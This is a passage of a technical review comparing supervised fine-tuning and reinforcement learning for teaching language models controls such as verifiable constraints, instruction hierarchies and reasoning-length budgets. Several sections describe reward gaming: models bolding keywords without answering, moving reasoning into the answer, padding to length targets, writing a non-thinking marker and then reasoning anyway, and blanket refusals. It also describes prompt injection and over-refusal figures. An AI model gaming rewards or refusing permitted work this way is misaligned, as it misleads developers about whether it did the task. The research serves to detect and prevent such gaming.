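Later work also attributes much of the gap to how researchers train and test SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) narrows the gap in vision-language models by filtering the SFT data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that during SFT on long reasoning, performance on other tasks dips and then rises above its starting level, so testing early in training can make SFT look worse than it is. Longer training doesn't always help, though. Lin and colleagues saw performance rise and then collapse when their demonstrations contained only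 answers and the rule never changed.

### Turning demonstrations into a reward

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, used the same demonstrations for both methods. For SFT, the model copies each reference answer as usual. For RL, it writes eight answers of its own, and each earns a reward for being close in meaning to the reference. To measure closeness, a separate embedding model turns each text into a vector $E$, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

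$$r(y,y^*)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ the reference.

On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers, RL alone often beat SFT alone. On one of the two datasets, Qwen2.5-7B won 26.3% of comparisons after RL, 21.0% after SFT, and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL.

The picture changes on IFEval, a test of 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required word. These are the scores after training on 100,000 examples from the other dataset, with the larger of two embedding models:

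| Starting model | Before | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.2% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 81.5% |

RL alone made Llama slightly worse at following precise instructions, while SFT more than tripled its score. The reward is the probable cause. If the instruction is to avoid capital letters, an answer with capitals still means much the same as the reference, so it earns almost the same reward. SFT trains the model to copy the reference token by token, so the model also learns to use lowercase. RL did much better with the Qwen models, which started out following far more of the instructions. On the first dataset, it beat SFT for Qwen2.5-7B, 57.4% to 50.4%.

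After SFT, the same reward helped all three models. The paper's overall conclusion that RL outperforms SFT fits its tests of general answer quality better than its test of how exactly models follow instructions.

### Constraints that a program can check

A more direct approach is to reward the model for meeting the constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models this way with GRPO on the 25 kinds of constraint from IFEval and 29 new ones. They tested the models on IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 other constraints, such as writing two statements for every question.

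Each training prompt combined an ordinary request with one or more constraints, and the model earned reward for each constraint it met. There are more than three million ways to choose five kinds of constraint out of 54, although some constraints contradict each other. Most of the experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. Training on up to five or six constraints at once worked better than training on up to three, even though the tests never combine more than three.

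The table shows what happened to a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been through SFT and preference training.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| RL on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| RL on constraints and answer quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

The gain of 19 points on IFBench is good evidence that RL taught something more general than the training constraints, but it is less clear that RL was necessary. On a shared set of prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses answers collected in advance to make a good answer more likely relative to a bad one. Starting from the same Tülu model, GRPO scored ten points higher than DPO on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3). With 300 prompts, a score near 30 has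 a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the IFBench difference could easily be chance. GRPO's IFBench score was 14 points lower here than in the main run, so the choice of prompts or the length of training seems to have mattered more for transfer than the choice between GRPO and DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues did not train a version with SFT on the same constraints.

RL has a practical advantage when a prompt combines several instructions, because good demonstrations become scarce. Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five other models, and the best model met every constraint on only 26% of prompts. Of the fully correct answers, 54% had one constraint to meet and 2% had five. A developer who wants demonstrations that meet five constraints would have to discard most of what the models write. In RL, an answer that meets three of the five still receives some reward.

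RL also worked here on base models that had never been through SFT. Llama-3.1-8B reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, beating the Tülu model on unseen constraints. The base models used a prompt template that encouraged reasoning, which may explain the lead. Chu and colleagues' card-game runs failed, probably because the game needed an equation in a set format, whereas a program can check almost any text for length or keywords. But a model can meet the constraints without being very useful. After the same training, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved only 15% of GSM8K and won 1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

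### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the question

Tülu's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 because the reward covered only the constraints. One prompt combined a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit with constraints on length, highlighting and keywords. The trained model didn't answer the question and just repeated the keywords in bold. Models can game length controls in similar ways.

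Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade how well answers dealt with the request, leaving out the constraint. The answers from before RL got higher grades on both IFEval and IFBench. Some loss is unavoidable with odd constraints. For example, even the best possible summary will be poor if each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

Their remedy adds a second score $S$ from a reward model that rates general answer quality. If $V$ is the reward for the constraints, the total is

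$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

A well-written answer earns extra reward only if it meets some of the constraints. Training with this extra reward recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score but gave up about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The two runs also differed in other settings, including the number of answers per prompt, so the extra reward may not fully explain these changes.

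### Whose instruction takes priority

A model often gets instructions from several sources at once. The system prompt may tell it to keep a password secret while a user asks for the password. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page may contain text telling the model to forward someone's emails. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources. OpenAI's ranks the system first, then the developer, the user, and the output of tools such as web search.

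Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the right behaviour precisely. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses and $C_i$ the responses that satisfy the $i$-th source, starting from the top. Then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the developer asks for JSON and the user asks for French, the model should write French inside JSON. If the user asks for plain text instead, no response satisfies both, so the model should follow the developer's request and return JSON.

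Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI published the first training recipe in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They generated two kinds of demonstration. When instructions agreed, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible.

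GPT-3.5 Turbo became up to 63% more robust to attacks, and up to 34% more robust to kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had left out of the training data. It also refused more harmless requests on two tests, one with questions about the system prompt and the other with requests that looked like attacks. Although the method centres on demonstrations, the training used both SFT and RL from human feedback, so the results don't show the effect of the demonstrations alone.

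Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) directly compared reinforcement learning (GRPO) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They took 7,192 prompts with a checkable constraint in the system prompt and had another model rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with that constraint. The system prompts did not change, so the same program could still check the answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on these prompts with GRPO, prompting it to reason about how the two instructions relate before answering. For SFT, they used 60,000 answers with reasoning from the larger gpt-oss-120b.

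| Training | Instructions agree | Instructions conflict | General knowledge (MMLU) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the same hint to reason | 89.0% | 46.5% | 80.9% | 93.4% |
| SFT on all weights | 85.6% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| SFT on a small add-on | 84.5% | 66.4% | 78.3% | 85.8% |
| RL | 89.9% | 63.5% | 80.6% | 94.2% |

SFT taught the priority rule about as well as RL did, but only SFT harmed the model's other abilities. Some of this harm may come from copying an unrelated model's reasoning style, which Liang and colleagues may have avoided by using demonstrations from models closely related to the student. Zheng and colleagues did not try demonstrations written by Qwen3-8B itself.

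RL only slightly increased needless refusals here. With safety rules in the system prompt, the trained model complied with 97.6% of harmless requests, down from 99.2%, while its compliance with harmful ones fell from 64% to 41%. Reasoning during training seems to have been important for limiting needless refusals, since a version trained without it complied with 28% of harmful requests but only 78% of harmless ones.

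Guo and colleagues used RL on GPT-5-Mini, a much stronger starting model. Their tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word, and a program scores each one. During training, an attacker model writes the conflicting message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it to make it more effective, so the attacks get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves.

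Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. People paid to break the model succeeded on 36% of tasks before training and 12% after. The score rose from 83% to 95% when developer and user instructions conflicted, but stayed at 86% when system and developer instructions did.

If every training prompt that mentions a password is an attempt to steal it, a model can earn full reward by always refusing. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. Leaving these tasks out raised robustness from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the average score on tests of needless refusal from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations from 77% to 61%. Like the varied rules in Sokoban, these tasks make the model read the instruction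 to earn its reward.

With all the tasks included, needless refusals did not increase overall. The model answered 100% of harmless requests resembling its training tasks, up from 79%, and 90% of those in an outside test, down from 91%. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chat fell modestly, from 71% to 66%.

The 2024 and 2026 results can't show whether RL handles refusals better than demonstrations do, because the starting models and tests differ and GPT-5-Mini was already fairly robust. Preference training is an alternative to both. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a form of DPO to a five-level hierarchy and weights more serious violations more heavily in the loss. *IH-Challenge*, by contrast, uses pass-or-fail scoring, so a model gets the same score for leaking a PIN as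 for using a banned word.

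## How models satisfy the reward without obeying the control

A model games a control when it earns the reward for obeying a signal without doing what the user meant by it. In training on written instructions, for example, models repeated keywords in bold, and could have refused every request that mentioned a password. Gaming doesn't require intent, since some outputs score well for the wrong reason. It earns a high reward, unlike failing to learn the control, so the training curves look like success.

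Gaming is possible wherever the reward measures something other than what the user wants:

| Where the gap is | What the user wants | What the reward measures | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the output goes unmeasured | Less reasoning | Length of the thinking section | To reason in the answer |
| Filler counts | More useful reasoning | Number of tokens | To repeat itself |
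| One response is always safe | Short, correct answers | Staying short | To answer without working anything out |
| Settings share one average | Every mode works | Average reward over the modes | To improve one mode and damage another |

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

ThinkDial reports the best-documented case of reasoning moving to another part of the output. During RL, He and colleagues noticed more and more reasoning in the answer section, after the marker that closes the thinking section. They call this "Reasoning Length Hacking" and added a penalty to stop it. Without the penalty, the thinking section got shorter as intended, but the answers grew so much that the model used more tokens in total.

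In one example, the model is asked to count triples of whole numbers. In its thinking section, it restates the problem in a few sentences, then writes that it will stop in order to balance depth with efficiency. In its answer section, it works through the algebra, writes "But wait", corrects an earlier mistake, and counts the solutions more than once before reaching the right total.

He and colleagues trace the model's habit of reasoning in its answers to their own low-mode warm-start demonstrations, which paired shortened reasoning traces with newly written answers. If a trace was cut before it reached a solution, the new answer usually had to finish the reasoning to be correct. Filtering for correct answers therefore probably selected for demonstrations with reasoning in the answer. RL then reinforced the habit because it let the model shorten its thinking and still get problems right.

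### Why counting every token didn't prevent it

This result is puzzling because the published reward should have discouraged it. The reward's length score counts the whole response, so moving 1,000 tokens from the thinking section to the answer doesn't raise the score, and making the response longer lowers it.

This may be partly because the reward does not depend on where the reasoning goes. Two correct responses of 3,000 tokens earn the same reward whether the reasoning comes before or after the marker. The demonstrations had already taught the model to close its thinking early, and the length score gave it no incentive to change back.

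Correctness also outweighs length in the reward. In low mode, the longest response in a group still earns 0.5 if it is correct, and the shortest earns 0 if it is wrong. A model that closes its thinking too early to solve the problem therefore earns more by working out the solution at length in its answer than by giving a short wrong answer.

Because each response's length is scored relative to the others in its group, a pair of responses with 2,000 and 4,000 tokens gets the same length scores as a pair with 4,000 and 8,000. The reward favours the shorter response in each pair but doesn't hold length to any fixed level.

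If this is right, "hacking" is a slightly misleading name, because the length reward did more to allow the leakage than to encourage it. Measuring answer lengths in the version of ThinkDial trained without the mode demonstrations would test this. If its answers stayed short, the demonstrations would be the main cause of the leakage.

### A penalty on telltale words

The penalty is based on words such as "Wait", "Actually", "Alternatively" and "However" in the answer section. A response gains 0.5 if that section has none of these words and loses 0.5 if it has any. The table lists some low-mode rewards calculated from the published formulas.

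| Response | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, shortest in its group, no such words in the answer | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Correct, longest, no such words in the answer | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correct, longest, such words in the answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, shortest, no such words in the answer | 0 | 0.5 |

The second and third rows show that the penalty works as intended, since the reward now depends on where the model reasons. But a short wrong answer now also earns more reward than a long correct one that reasons in the wrong place, so the penalty can reduce accuracy.

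A model could also avoid the penalty by rewording its stray reasoning. "But wait, let's check the case of zero" loses half a point, while "Checking the case of zero" is not penalized. An answer that uses "however" in an ordinary sentence also loses half a point, even though it contains no stray reasoning.

The results suggest that rewording was not widespread. Reworded reasoning would still add length, but He and colleagues found that with the penalty, answers stayed concise and total tokens fell. However, the length phase of training lasted only 40 steps, so the model had little time to find a way around a word list.

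### When the reward looks only at the first token

AutoThink, a 2025 method, trains a model to choose whether to reason. Its reward treated a response as non-thinking if it began with the marker that closes the thinking section, and gave a higher reward for a correct non-thinking response than for a correct thinking one. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the first stage of training, the model's "non-thinking" responses on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses. The model had learned to write the closing marker first and then reason anyway, which earned the higher reward when the answer was correct.

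A fixed limit on the length of non-thinking responses catches only some of this, because a reasoned response to an easy question can be shorter than a direct answer to a hard one. Gan and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each question. They sample several responses, and for those that use the thinking section, they average the length of the text after it. The limit is twice that average, so if the average is 400 tokens, a non-thinking response may use 800. A non-thinking response within the limit earns 2 points if correct and loses 1 if wrong, while one over the limit loses 2 either way. A thinking response earns 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong.

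With this reward and no supervised warm start, fewer than 10% of non-thinking responses contained hidden reasoning on every benchmark, and token use fell by about half. But the method assumes that the text after the thinking section contains no reasoning, which was not true of ThinkDial. If reasoning leaked into the answers of a model trained this way, the limit would rise with it.

Reasoning can also return without any bonus for hiding it. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with thinking switched off and rewarded only correct answers, yet reasoning came back. To find out why, they sampled answers from the original 8B model and compared correct and wrong answers to the same question. The correct ones ranked about three percentile points higher on a measure of resemblance to the model's thinking-mode text. A single update computed from the rewards moved the model's internal activations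 towards thinking mode. When they shuffled the rewards within each group, the movement was smaller and in the opposite direction. The difference between correct and wrong answers is small, but RL reinforces it at every step, and a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize reasoning when thinking is switched off.

### Models that keep reasoning after a cut-off

Misplaced reasoning can occur without a length reward. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 lets a user set a limit on thinking tokens, which the software around the model enforces. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts the closing marker at the next line break, or after 500 tokens if no line break comes.

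*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes two failures that occurred when software closed the thinking section early, which the model had never learned to handle. The model often wrote a longer answer to compensate for the lost reasoning. With small thinking budgets, it also often kept writing as if it were still thinking, then wrote the closing marker a second time.

The developers fixed this by adding demonstrations to the last stage of SFT. In these examples, the reasoning stopped abruptly after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but the final answer was unchanged. After this training, the longer answers disappeared and the model consistently wrote a single closing marker. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the next family of models uses the same kind of budget control.

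ThinkDial also trained on shortened traces, with the opposite result, probably because it handled the answers differently from NVIDIA. ThinkDial generated a new answer after cutting the reasoning, and that answer had to make up for what was missing. NVIDIA kept the original answer, which followed the full reasoning. The two projects differ in too many other ways for this to be a controlled comparison. NVIDIA's method also trains the model to state conclusions that its visible reasoning hasn't reached, which could encourage confident guessing on hard problems.

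### Filler that meets a length target

When a reward favours length, a model can get it by adding text that doesn't help solve the problem. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward that favoured short correct answers over long correct ones, but penalised long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. The aim was to make the model think longer about problems it couldn't yet solve. After enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", a rough sign that a model is trying another approach, became less common.

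The researchers penalized repeated word sequences, applying the penalty to the repeated tokens instead of the whole output. This improved test results and shortened the reasoning. But when the model's accuracy was lower, it gained more from length and the penalty had to be stronger, so a setting that works on easy problems may be too weak on hard ones. A model could presumably also avoid an exact-match penalty by repeating itself in different words.

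Length rewards can do harm without repetition. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) discusses "length hacking" under the reward

$$r=\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\pm 1$$

where $L$ is the output's length, $L_{\max}$ is the most the model can write, and the last term is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. Stretching every output from 50% of the maximum to 90% earns an extra 0.4. Each percentage point of lost accuracy costs 0.02, so the stretching pays unless accuracy falls by more than 20 points. In the experiment, outputs grew, more of them hit the maximum before they were complete, and accuracy fell. The researchers also tried rewarding words such as "wait" and "verify", with no extra credit after 20 of them. Of the methods they tried for encouraging longer reasoning, this was the only one that didn't noticeably hurt accuracy.

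A reward for using special tokens can have a similar effect. *ATLAS* (2026) uses such a reward to train a model to reason about images with special tokens. When the researchers removed a penalty for overuse, the model wrote up to 18.7 of these tokens per output just to increase its reward. Its average score on a test of visual understanding fell from 51.3 to 47.0.

Repetition isn't inevitable, though. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded a model for format and length without checking its answers, and tracked the longest repeated passage in each output. Repetition was high at first, mainly because of formatting errors, but fell sharply after about 15 steps and stayed low.

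### What L1's reward pays for padding

L1's reward, which deducts 0.0003 for each token above or below the target, also pays for padding. Suppose the prompt asks for 4,000 tokens and the problem needs only 600:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, 600 tokens | −0.02 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1.00 |

The short correct answer scores below a padded wrong one. This reversal is rare in L1's training, since a 600-token answer scores below zero only for targets above 3,933 tokens, which make up less than 2% of the range. The incentive to pad is much more common, because whenever the target is longer than the problem requires, every extra token up to the target adds 0.0003 to the reward, even if it contributes nothing.

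Aggarwal and Welleck state that this reward pushes the model to reach the target even when fewer tokens would do. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the user wants, because a model asked for 4,000 tokens will produce that length but may not fill it with useful thought.

The evidence on what L1 does with the extra tokens is mixed. Its longer outputs are more accurate and contain more checking, so they can't be all filler. The ratio of thinking to answer length also stays fairly steady, so the model isn't just lengthening the final answer. But L1-Max, which isn't rewarded for padding, often did at least as well with far fewer tokens, so a good part of L1-Exact's output was probably unnecessary.

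### Responses that are always safe

Refusing is a safe response when the reward never penalises it. For a length control, the equivalent is a very short answer, which a model can produce even for a problem it can't solve.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) finds that rewards based on length comparisons within a group, the type that ThinkDial builds on, tend to produce overly short answers, particularly to simple questions. In one such run, total reward rose while accuracy on the training problems at first fell, so the reward alone would have made training look successful.

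A reward for shorter outputs may keep shortening them until training is stopped. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) followed a 7B model trained with ShorterBetter. Accuracy settled during the first 200 steps, then declined as the outputs kept shrinking. They were still getting shorter after 600 steps, and eventually the model left its thinking section empty. For someone who asked for less reasoning, the model was better at 200 steps than at 600. Developers who use such a reward need to test the model regularly and decide when to stop training.

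### One setting at another's expense

A rising reward can hide interference between modes, such as the loss of accuracy in ThinkDial's high mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change to the model raises the reward by 0.30 in low mode and 0.15 in medium mode but lowers it by 0.20 in high mode. If training uses the three modes equally, the average reward rises by about 0.08, so the update goes ahead.

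In this case, unlike the others, the model isn't exploiting a badly measured setting. The best policy would use the prompt to do well in all three modes, so longer training might fix the problem. A developer can detect it by tracking each mode's reward separately.

### Remedies and their limits

Counting all tokens stops a model from lowering its measured length by moving text to a section that isn't counted, but as ThinkDial shows, it doesn't control whether the reasoning goes in the thinking section or the answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses separate length terms for the two sections. When a reward model judged open-ended answers, the answers grew longer but the thinking didn't, so the researchers penalised long answers and required the thinking to grow along with the answer. A low-effort mode would need a different rule for its thinking section but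 could use the same penalty on long answers.

A count of tokens also doesn't distinguish useful reasoning from waste. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes this objection to penalties on total length. Its method doesn't penalise concise responses. When a response is too long, it penalises only some of the tokens past a reference length, those where the model was most uncertain about what to write next. This is more selective, but uncertainty is only a proxy for waste, since a model may also be uncertain at the point where it finds its mistake.

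**Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct** prevents a model from gaining reward with short wrong answers. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies a score for correctness by a score for brevity, so a wrong or empty response gets no reward. L1-Max also multiplies the two. One drawback of *HMPO*'s version is that a correct answer over the budget also gets no reward.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with the reward for correctness often lowers performance, even when only correct answers pay the penalty. One of the problems it identifies is a diluted baseline for length. An example shows how wrong answers can cause this. Suppose a short correct answer earns 0.9, a long correct one 0.7 and a wrong one 0, and GRPO subtracts the average of a group of eight:

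| Group | Average | Short correct | Long correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: four short correct, four long correct | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Hard: one short correct, one long correct, six wrong | 0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

Training makes long answers less likely on the easy problem but more likely on the hard one, because the wrong answers there lower the average reward. A low-effort setting trained this way may shorten answers to easy problems but have little effect on hard ones, where users would save the most tokens. The rule also doesn't prevent reasoning from leaking into the answer, since an answer that contains leaked reasoning can still be correct.

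**Testing with measures absent from the reward** is the most general remedy, because it can reveal gaming that the developer didn't foresee. Several of the measures already mentioned are easy to compute, such as the length of the answer section, the share of outputs that finish, the number of closing markers and the longest repeated passage. Measuring only accuracy and thinking tokens would have made ThinkDial's leakage look like an improvement.

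*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an audit for padding. One of its rewards gave three points for writing at least three lines of thinking, whether or not the answer was correct, so a model could earn them with filler. On 1,319 school maths problems, the trained model wrote about six lines on average. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Empty padding would not produce that pattern, but the audit can't rule out subtler ways of gaming the reward, such as adding arithmetic that doesn't help.

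Word counts are weaker evidence, since a model can reason without writing "wait". Zhu and colleagues used a measure that depends less on particular words. They had the original model calculate how probable each output was under the thinking prompt and under the non-thinking prompt. The average difference per token is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log\pi_0(y_t\mid p_{\text{think}},y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid p_{\text{off}},y_{<t})\right]$$

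where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $T$ is the output's length, and the two $p$'s are the same question with thinking on and off. A higher value means that the text looks more like thinking. After RL with thinking switched off, outputs from the 8B model scored higher than the original model's non-thinking outputs in 94% of comparisons, where no change would give 50%.

Liu and Honavar tested whether the hidden reasoning caused the higher scores, which resemblance alone doesn't prove, by changing activations during generation. They measured how far training had moved a model towards its thinking mode, then reversed that movement while it answered with thinking off. Across nine trained models that had improved, this removed 42% to 79% of the gain in accuracy. Reversing a random direction had almost no effect. The test needs access to the model's activations, so a customer who can only send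 prompts can't run it.

A measure of whether a model reasons in its answers becomes less informative once developers train on it. After ThinkDial's keyword penalty, a lack of "wait" in the answers could mean the model had stopped reasoning there or only stopped using the word. Answer length was still useful evidence because the reward didn't score it separately.

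## Whether the control holds on new tasks, new values and after more training

A model can obey a control perfectly during training and still fail to obey it elsewhere, because the training data often fit more than one rule.

### One signal, two possible meanings

Suppose a developer demonstrates a new token with short answers. Short answers are easiest to get right on easy questions, so the developer uses the token only on easy questions and demonstrates long reasoning without it on hard ones. The token could then mean "answer briefly" or "this question is easy". Both meanings fit the training data equally well, as with the fixed card values in Chu and colleagues' game, so neither SFT nor RL on the same prompts would favour one over the other.

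ThinkDial's demonstrations partly have this problem. Its 800 easy problems with no reasoning appear only in low mode, where they make up more than a third of the examples. The other low-mode examples help to separate the two meanings, because they show shortened reasoning on problems that also appear in the other modes. The low-mode prompt also helps by asking for speed in plain English, which a new token would not do.

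A developer can tell the two meanings apart by testing the combinations that training left out. The lengths here are invented:

| Question | Token | Length if it means "answer briefly" | Length if it means "this question is easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (in training) | present | 200 | 200 |
| Hard (in training) | absent | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Hard (new) | present | 400 | 4,500 |
| Easy (new) | absent | 3,000 | 300 |

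In the third column, the token sets the length. In the fourth, the length depends on the question's difficulty, and the token is only a hint about that difficulty, so a plainly hard question can outweigh it.

A short answer to a hard question still wouldn't be conclusive, because a strong hint might make the model treat the question as easy. The developer could also ask the model, with and without the token, to estimate what share of students would solve the question. If the estimate is higher with the token, the token carries information about difficulty. A second check is to try the token on an easy but long task, such as writing out the numbers from 1 to 300 in words. The token should shorten that output if it means "answer briefly", but not if it only means "this question is easy".

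It is simpler to prevent the ambiguity by pairing every setting with every kind of question. L1 does this with random token targets, and DeepSeek does it by sampling each training prompt at every effort level.

### New tasks

L1 trained only on maths, and Aggarwal and Welleck tested its length control on two other kinds of task. For general reasoning they used GPQA and law school admission questions (LSAT), and for general knowledge they used MMLU. They also trained the model for another 500 RL steps and repeated the measurements:

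| Tasks | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error after 500 more steps | Root-mean-square error after 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 24% | 33% |

On maths, overshoots and undershoots mostly cancel in the mean. On general knowledge, the two measures are almost equal, which suggests most outputs miss in the same direction. Aggarwal and Welleck found the largest errors at high token counts on tasks like MMLU, where long reasoning is mostly unnecessary. The model probably stops early because it has nothing left to work out. If so, it may have learned something like "think for N tokens if they help solve the problem", which fits maths training nearly as well as "think for N tokens".

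The extra training roughly halved the mean error on both kinds of new task. Aggarwal and Welleck don't mention adding other subjects, so the improvement presumably came from more maths. The training also slightly lowered accuracy at high token counts. They think stricter adherence left the model less room for long reasoning on hard problems.

Even before the extra training, longer targets brought higher accuracy on GPQA and LSAT. L1 came close to or matched the same underlying model trained without length requests. The relationship between length and accuracy was weaker on MMLU.

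In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, an off switch taught by SFT, with demonstrations only on maths questions, left most of the reasoning in place on GPQA. This looks worse than L1's result, but the two experiments differ in the control, the starting model and the measure, so they can't show that RL transfers better.

*CtrlCoT* (2026) has most of what a matched comparison would need. It teaches a token budget with SFT alone, using requests such as "Please answer using approximately 800 tokens for the reasoning". Each problem has several reasoning traces of different lengths, each labeled with its own length. A researcher could train L1's starting model on examples like these, using L1's problems and range of targets, and then compare the result with L1 on GPQA and MMLU.

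He and colleagues report that ThinkDial's three modes also work on GPQA, where they tested 198 questions eight times each. Their table of scores covers only maths, so it is hard to say how well the modes transferred. ThinkDial used demonstrations and RL, and it is unclear from the GPQA result which was responsible.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* claims that effort control learned on single responses transfers to agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased the model's score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, from 66.0% to 74.2%. However, according to the same paper, DeepSeek also applied the effort levels to agent tasks during training. The result therefore shows that the control works on agent tasks, but not that it transfers to them from single responses.

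### Untrained values

DeepSeek trained on a limited number of effort levels and says users can request levels in between. As evidence, it presents curves from effort 25 to 100, on which output length rises smoothly on eight reasoning benchmarks and accuracy doesn't fall on any. But the method description doesn't list the trained levels, so readers can't tell which points on the curves were new to the model. If training used 25, 50, 75 and 100, a curve through those four points could look just as smooth.

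An average can also hide how the model handles a new value. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the best lengths were 5,219 tokens at effort 50 and 7,219 at effort 75. Suppose a model asked for effort 60 behaves as if asked for 50 in 60% of its outputs and for 75 in the other 40%. It will average 6,019 tokens, the same as true interpolation would give. To tell the difference, a developer would have to check whether the output lengths for a single problem form one cluster or two.

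The control is even less certain to work at values outside the tested range. DeepSeek's scale starts at 1, but its curves start at 25 and its public service goes no lower than 50.

L1 gives better, though indirect, evidence of interpolation. It was trained for 700 steps with batches of 128. If each batch held 128 prompts, about 90,000 prompts were spread over 3,901 possible target lengths, or roughly 23 per target. That is very little practice at any one length, so the model must have applied what it learned from one target to nearby ones. Aggarwal and Welleck tested adherence at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, all within the training range, so their results don't show what L1 would do if asked for 8,000.

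*BudgetThinker* used budgets of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens in RL and tested budgets from 500 to 10,000, but neither end of the test range is a demanding test of adherence. The software around the model cuts the reasoning off at the limit, so the reasoning stays within a budget of 500 even if the model hasn't learned to follow it. Most answers to ordinary maths problems would stay under 10,000 tokens anyway.

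A model that learned only two settings can still be capable of behaviour between them. In *Mid-Think*, Yang and colleagues got intermediate amounts of reasoning from Qwen3-14B without further training. These are some of their results on MATH500:

| Reasoning budget | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 899 | 86.3% |
| 0.2 | 1,880 | 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 2,853 | 92.8% |
| 1 (on) | 4,904 | 94.4% |

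This suggests that the model has a medium-effort behavior that a prompt could select, but it doesn't test whether the model can interpret an untrained value in its prompt. That can be the harder part, since gpt-oss kept reasoning when asked for the untrained level "none".

A direct comparison of SFT and RL would train both methods without values in some range, say 1,500 to 2,500 tokens, and then test them on values in that range. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

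### Reworded and combined signals

Most of the evidence on rewording comes from SFT. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma new words, which lost about a quarter of their effect across different wordings and about half when a prompt combined two of the words. Training on varied wordings recovered most of both losses.

RL studies of length control have mostly kept the wording of the instruction fixed. L1 always used "Think for N tokens", and ThinkDial used one prompt for each mode, in both training and testing. It would be easy to try L1 on "Keep your reasoning to about a thousand words" or "Don't think for 3,000 tokens, 500 is enough". The second prompt would show whether the model follows the request or just uses the first number it finds. Pyatkin and colleagues found that RL on written constraints carried over to constraints absent from training, but those were ordinary English sentences that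 the model could partly follow beforehand.

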